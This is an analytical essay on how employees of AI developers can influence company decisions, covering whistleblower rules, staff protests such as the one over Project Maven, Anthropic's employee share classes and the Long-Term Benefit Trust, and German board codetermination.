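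Some developers once restricted employees' speech more than the law did. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and threatened in its documents to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign and said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI apologised, released former staff from the agreements and said it would not take back anyone's shares. In October 2024 it published a policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline and a ban on retaliation.

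Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety framework that staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about breaches. Reports about the officer were to go to a board member. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

Employees cannot easily rely on a company's own policy when they and the company disagree about the reason for a dismissal. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He later said that he had sent the board a memo about weak security, and that the company had told him this was part of the reason. OpenAI said that his security concerns had nothing to do with it and that he had leaked information. Unlike most company policies, SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the company once an employee shows that a protected report contributed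 to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

### Acting together

American labor law can protect employees who act together even if they have no union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ordered that seven machinists be reinstated after they walked out of a bitterly cold workshop. But the law protects action over pay and working conditions much more clearly than protests about what a company sells, and it excludes supervisors, who may include many senior researchers.

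The best-known protest at an AI developer was over Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google's contract to help with it became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees, or roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would let the contract expire the following year, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

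The protesters won much of what they had asked for, but it did not last. Other contractors, including Palantir, took on work for Maven, so the protest changed the military's suppliers more than its activities. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. It had already become less tolerant of protest, dismissing about 50 employees, by the protesters' count, in April 2024 after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon share to supply computing to the Israeli government. Giving in over Maven had cost Google much less than giving in over Nimbus would have, because the Maven contract was initially small, reportedly worth about $9 million.

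Staff at Google DeepMind have tried to make their influence more permanent. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking its leaders to end military use of its technology and set up a body to prevent it in future. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google dropping its weapons promise and working for Israel, and at least five colleagues had resigned over such concerns.

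A union at DeepMind would make it harder for Google to dismiss organisers one at a time, and its members could strike. However, Britain's statutory recognition procedure obliges an employer to bargain only about pay, hours and holidays, so management could refuse to discuss who may use a model.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* concerned the speed at which companies develop the most advanced AI, a much larger matter than one contract. That kind of request is harder for an employer to grant, because a developer that slows down alone may only fall behind, whereas Google could drop Maven alone. CBS News reported that by late September Dario Amodei had said the industry needed to "slow down" and let outsiders evaluate its models, and that Sam Altman had endorsed the idea. The letter's influence is difficult to judge because the summer's security incidents had given both men other reasons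 to take this position. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

Employees who resign publicly put pressure on a company by telling outsiders what they believe. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and said the leading companies were not doing enough about it. His warning received wide attention, but Anthropic is not known to have changed any decision because of it. Worried employees who resign also can no longer argue, run tests or refuse work inside the company. If the most cautious staff leave first, those who remain will be less inclined to object to the next launch.

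### What gives staff leverage

The 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff succeeded because nearly everyone signed it and Microsoft stood ready to hire them. Employees with scarce skills have the most leverage when a competitor can hire them. Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, for example, announced that he had joined OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, in the same month that he left OpenAI, according to Time.

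In the launch case, waiting for the retest costs the company $40 million. As a rough estimate, suppose that each evaluator who leaves costs it $3 million in lost work before a replacement is ready. Waiting would be cheaper than losing the evaluators only if at least 14 of them threatened to leave and the company believed them. If AI agents could do half of their work, the loss would fall to $1.5 million each, and at least 27 would have to make the threat.

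Developers are trying to automate this kind of work. Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus describes Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. Staff may therefore have more leverage now than in a few years. But for a while, automation could make the remaining experts harder to replace, since fewer people would understand what the AI agents were doing. A right written into a contract or policy would not depend on how hard staff are to replace.

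Employee shares have mixed effects. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 buyback in which longer-serving employees could sell up to 20% of their shares, for at most $2 million each, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion. An employee with $10 million in shares who sold the maximum would have kept $8 million worth. By May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to stol.it's *Anthropic plant vor Börsengang Gründerstimmenmehrheit*. Her remaining shares could then have been worth about $125 million, before accounting for dilution from later share issues.

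Someone with that much money can afford to resign on principle, but a 1% fall in the share price would cost her about $1.25 million. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in 2023. As Time points out, they held valuable equity, and Altman's dismissal threatened a company worth more than $80 billion. Many may sincerely have thought the board was wrong, but they also had a financial interest in opposing it.

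### Anthropic's employee shares

Anthropic planned to create a new class of voting shares, Class E, for employees other than the co-founders when it went public. According to its prospectus, these shares carry no claim on profits, and their holders can vote only on "certain limited matters". Financial Express reports the same terms from the revised prospectus.

Class E is separate from the ordinary Class A shares that employees may also own. The founders' Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined. However, Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A votes. Employees' ordinary shares could then help decide the result.

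Employees' ordinary votes would also count for more once too few founders remain. If there are fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the directors that the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) doesn't choose. They could not replace all of those directors at once, because the board would by then have staggered three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard.

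The employees' special shares may matter most for the LTBT. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. In September, stol.it reported that the planned employee shares would act as a deciding vote on certain questions, which fits his reading. But it also said that the founders' special shares would not count in board elections. In the final version they do, so the plans were still changing when the report was published.

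The trust's history makes such a power plausible. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes an original design in which a large majority of shareholders could check the trustees, and the required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. By early October 2026, according to loops, the company's charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, and cancelling the trust's special share required the trust's own consent. loops presumed that the trust agreement, which was not public, contained an override. The prospectus then provided for the trust's share to disappear in some circumstances, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as quoted by The Standard.

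None of this proves Mowshowitz's claim. The phrase "certain limited matters" could equally refer to the trust or to something minor. "Overruling" the trust might mean removing directors it elected, reducing its powers or abolishing its share, and each would affect the company differently. The claim is best treated as one informed reader's interpretation. The charter's exact terms for amending the trust's rights would settle it.

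If he is right, the employees can veto the founders' attempts to weaken the trust, but they cannot strengthen it without the founders' agreement. The evaluator also could not use her Class E shares to postpone the launch. At most, she and her colleagues could protect the trust, which elects most of the directors who might postpone it.

### Employee directors in Germany

In large German companies, employees elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. They usually elect a third of the members in companies with more than 500 employees. In companies with more than 2,000, they elect half, but the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

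A change in the law allowed economists to test what these directors do. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations had to give employees a third of the seats, with some exceptions such as family-owned companies. The government then abolished the requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared companies incorporated shortly before the change with those incorporated shortly after.

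The older companies might differ simply because they were older. The researchers therefore also looked at limited liability companies, which the change did not affect because those with fewer than 500 employees had never had to include employee directors. The comparison is:

Effect of employee directors = (older stock corporations − newer stock corporations) − (older limited liability companies − newer limited liability companies)

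For example, if older stock corporations had 10% more capital than newer ones, and older limited liability companies had 4% more than newer ones, the estimated effect would be 6 percentage points. The estimate is sound only if age would have affected both kinds of company in the same way.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found that companies with employee directors had more capital, both in total and per worker, and outsourced less. Economists had often predicted that owners would instead invest less if workers gained power, for fear that the workers would take the returns as higher wages. Wages at the companies with employee directors did not rise compared with those at similar companies, and there was no clear effect on profits.

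The study is evidence against the worry that staff would use board seats mainly to enrich themselves at the company's expense. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because it didn't measure harm to the public and most of the companies were far smaller and less hazardous than a leading AI developer. Employee directors had only a third of the votes and could not have forced a decision, so the results probably reflect better communication or bargaining.

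Even giving employees half the seats on a board may not protect outsiders. Employees held 10 of the 20 seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Some of its engineers knew about the software, but there is no good evidence that the employee directors did. Like Blue Bell's directors, they could not act on a danger nobody had reported to them.

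On a seven-member board, a third would mean two employee directors. They couldn't halt the launch alone, but the evaluator could tell them about her test directly, and they could question the chief executive before the launch date. They would owe their seats to the whole workforce, including many people whose bonuses or shares depend on launching on time. Reserving a seat for safety staff would avoid that problem, though other employees might reasonably ask why only safety staff deserved a director.

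### Whether staff should have this influence

Nobody outside an AI developer chooses its employees, and the public can't vote them out if they stop a useful product. Many of them own shares in the company. The employees are also a small group of well-paid specialists who chose to work on AI, so their views may differ from those of the people a model could harm or help.

One reply is that executives and directors aren't neutral either. They too own shares, and the public doesn't elect them. This is a fair objection to leaving every decision to them, but it doesn't show that staff would decide better. The case for staff influence is stronger when staff don't decide for the company. An evaluator who reports a danger to California's attorney general passes the question to an elected official, and an engineer who declines a task decides only what he will do, so neither needs a mandate from the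 public.

Collective pressure is harder to defend, because a determined workforce can impose its preference on everyone else. Google employees who protested Project Maven persuaded the company to give up work that an elected government wanted done. Their supporters can answer that the government was free to hire someone else, and did. That answer is weaker if employees at every capable supplier share the protesters' opinion. It also doesn't apply to OpenAI's staff, who in 2023 reversed the decision of a board whose duty was to humanity.

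Employees don't need to be as neutral when they vote on a few constitutional questions, such as the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), as when they vote on a launch. They would only have to be harder to persuade than seven founders. But they might be easy to persuade if they expected the share price to rise once the trust was gone.
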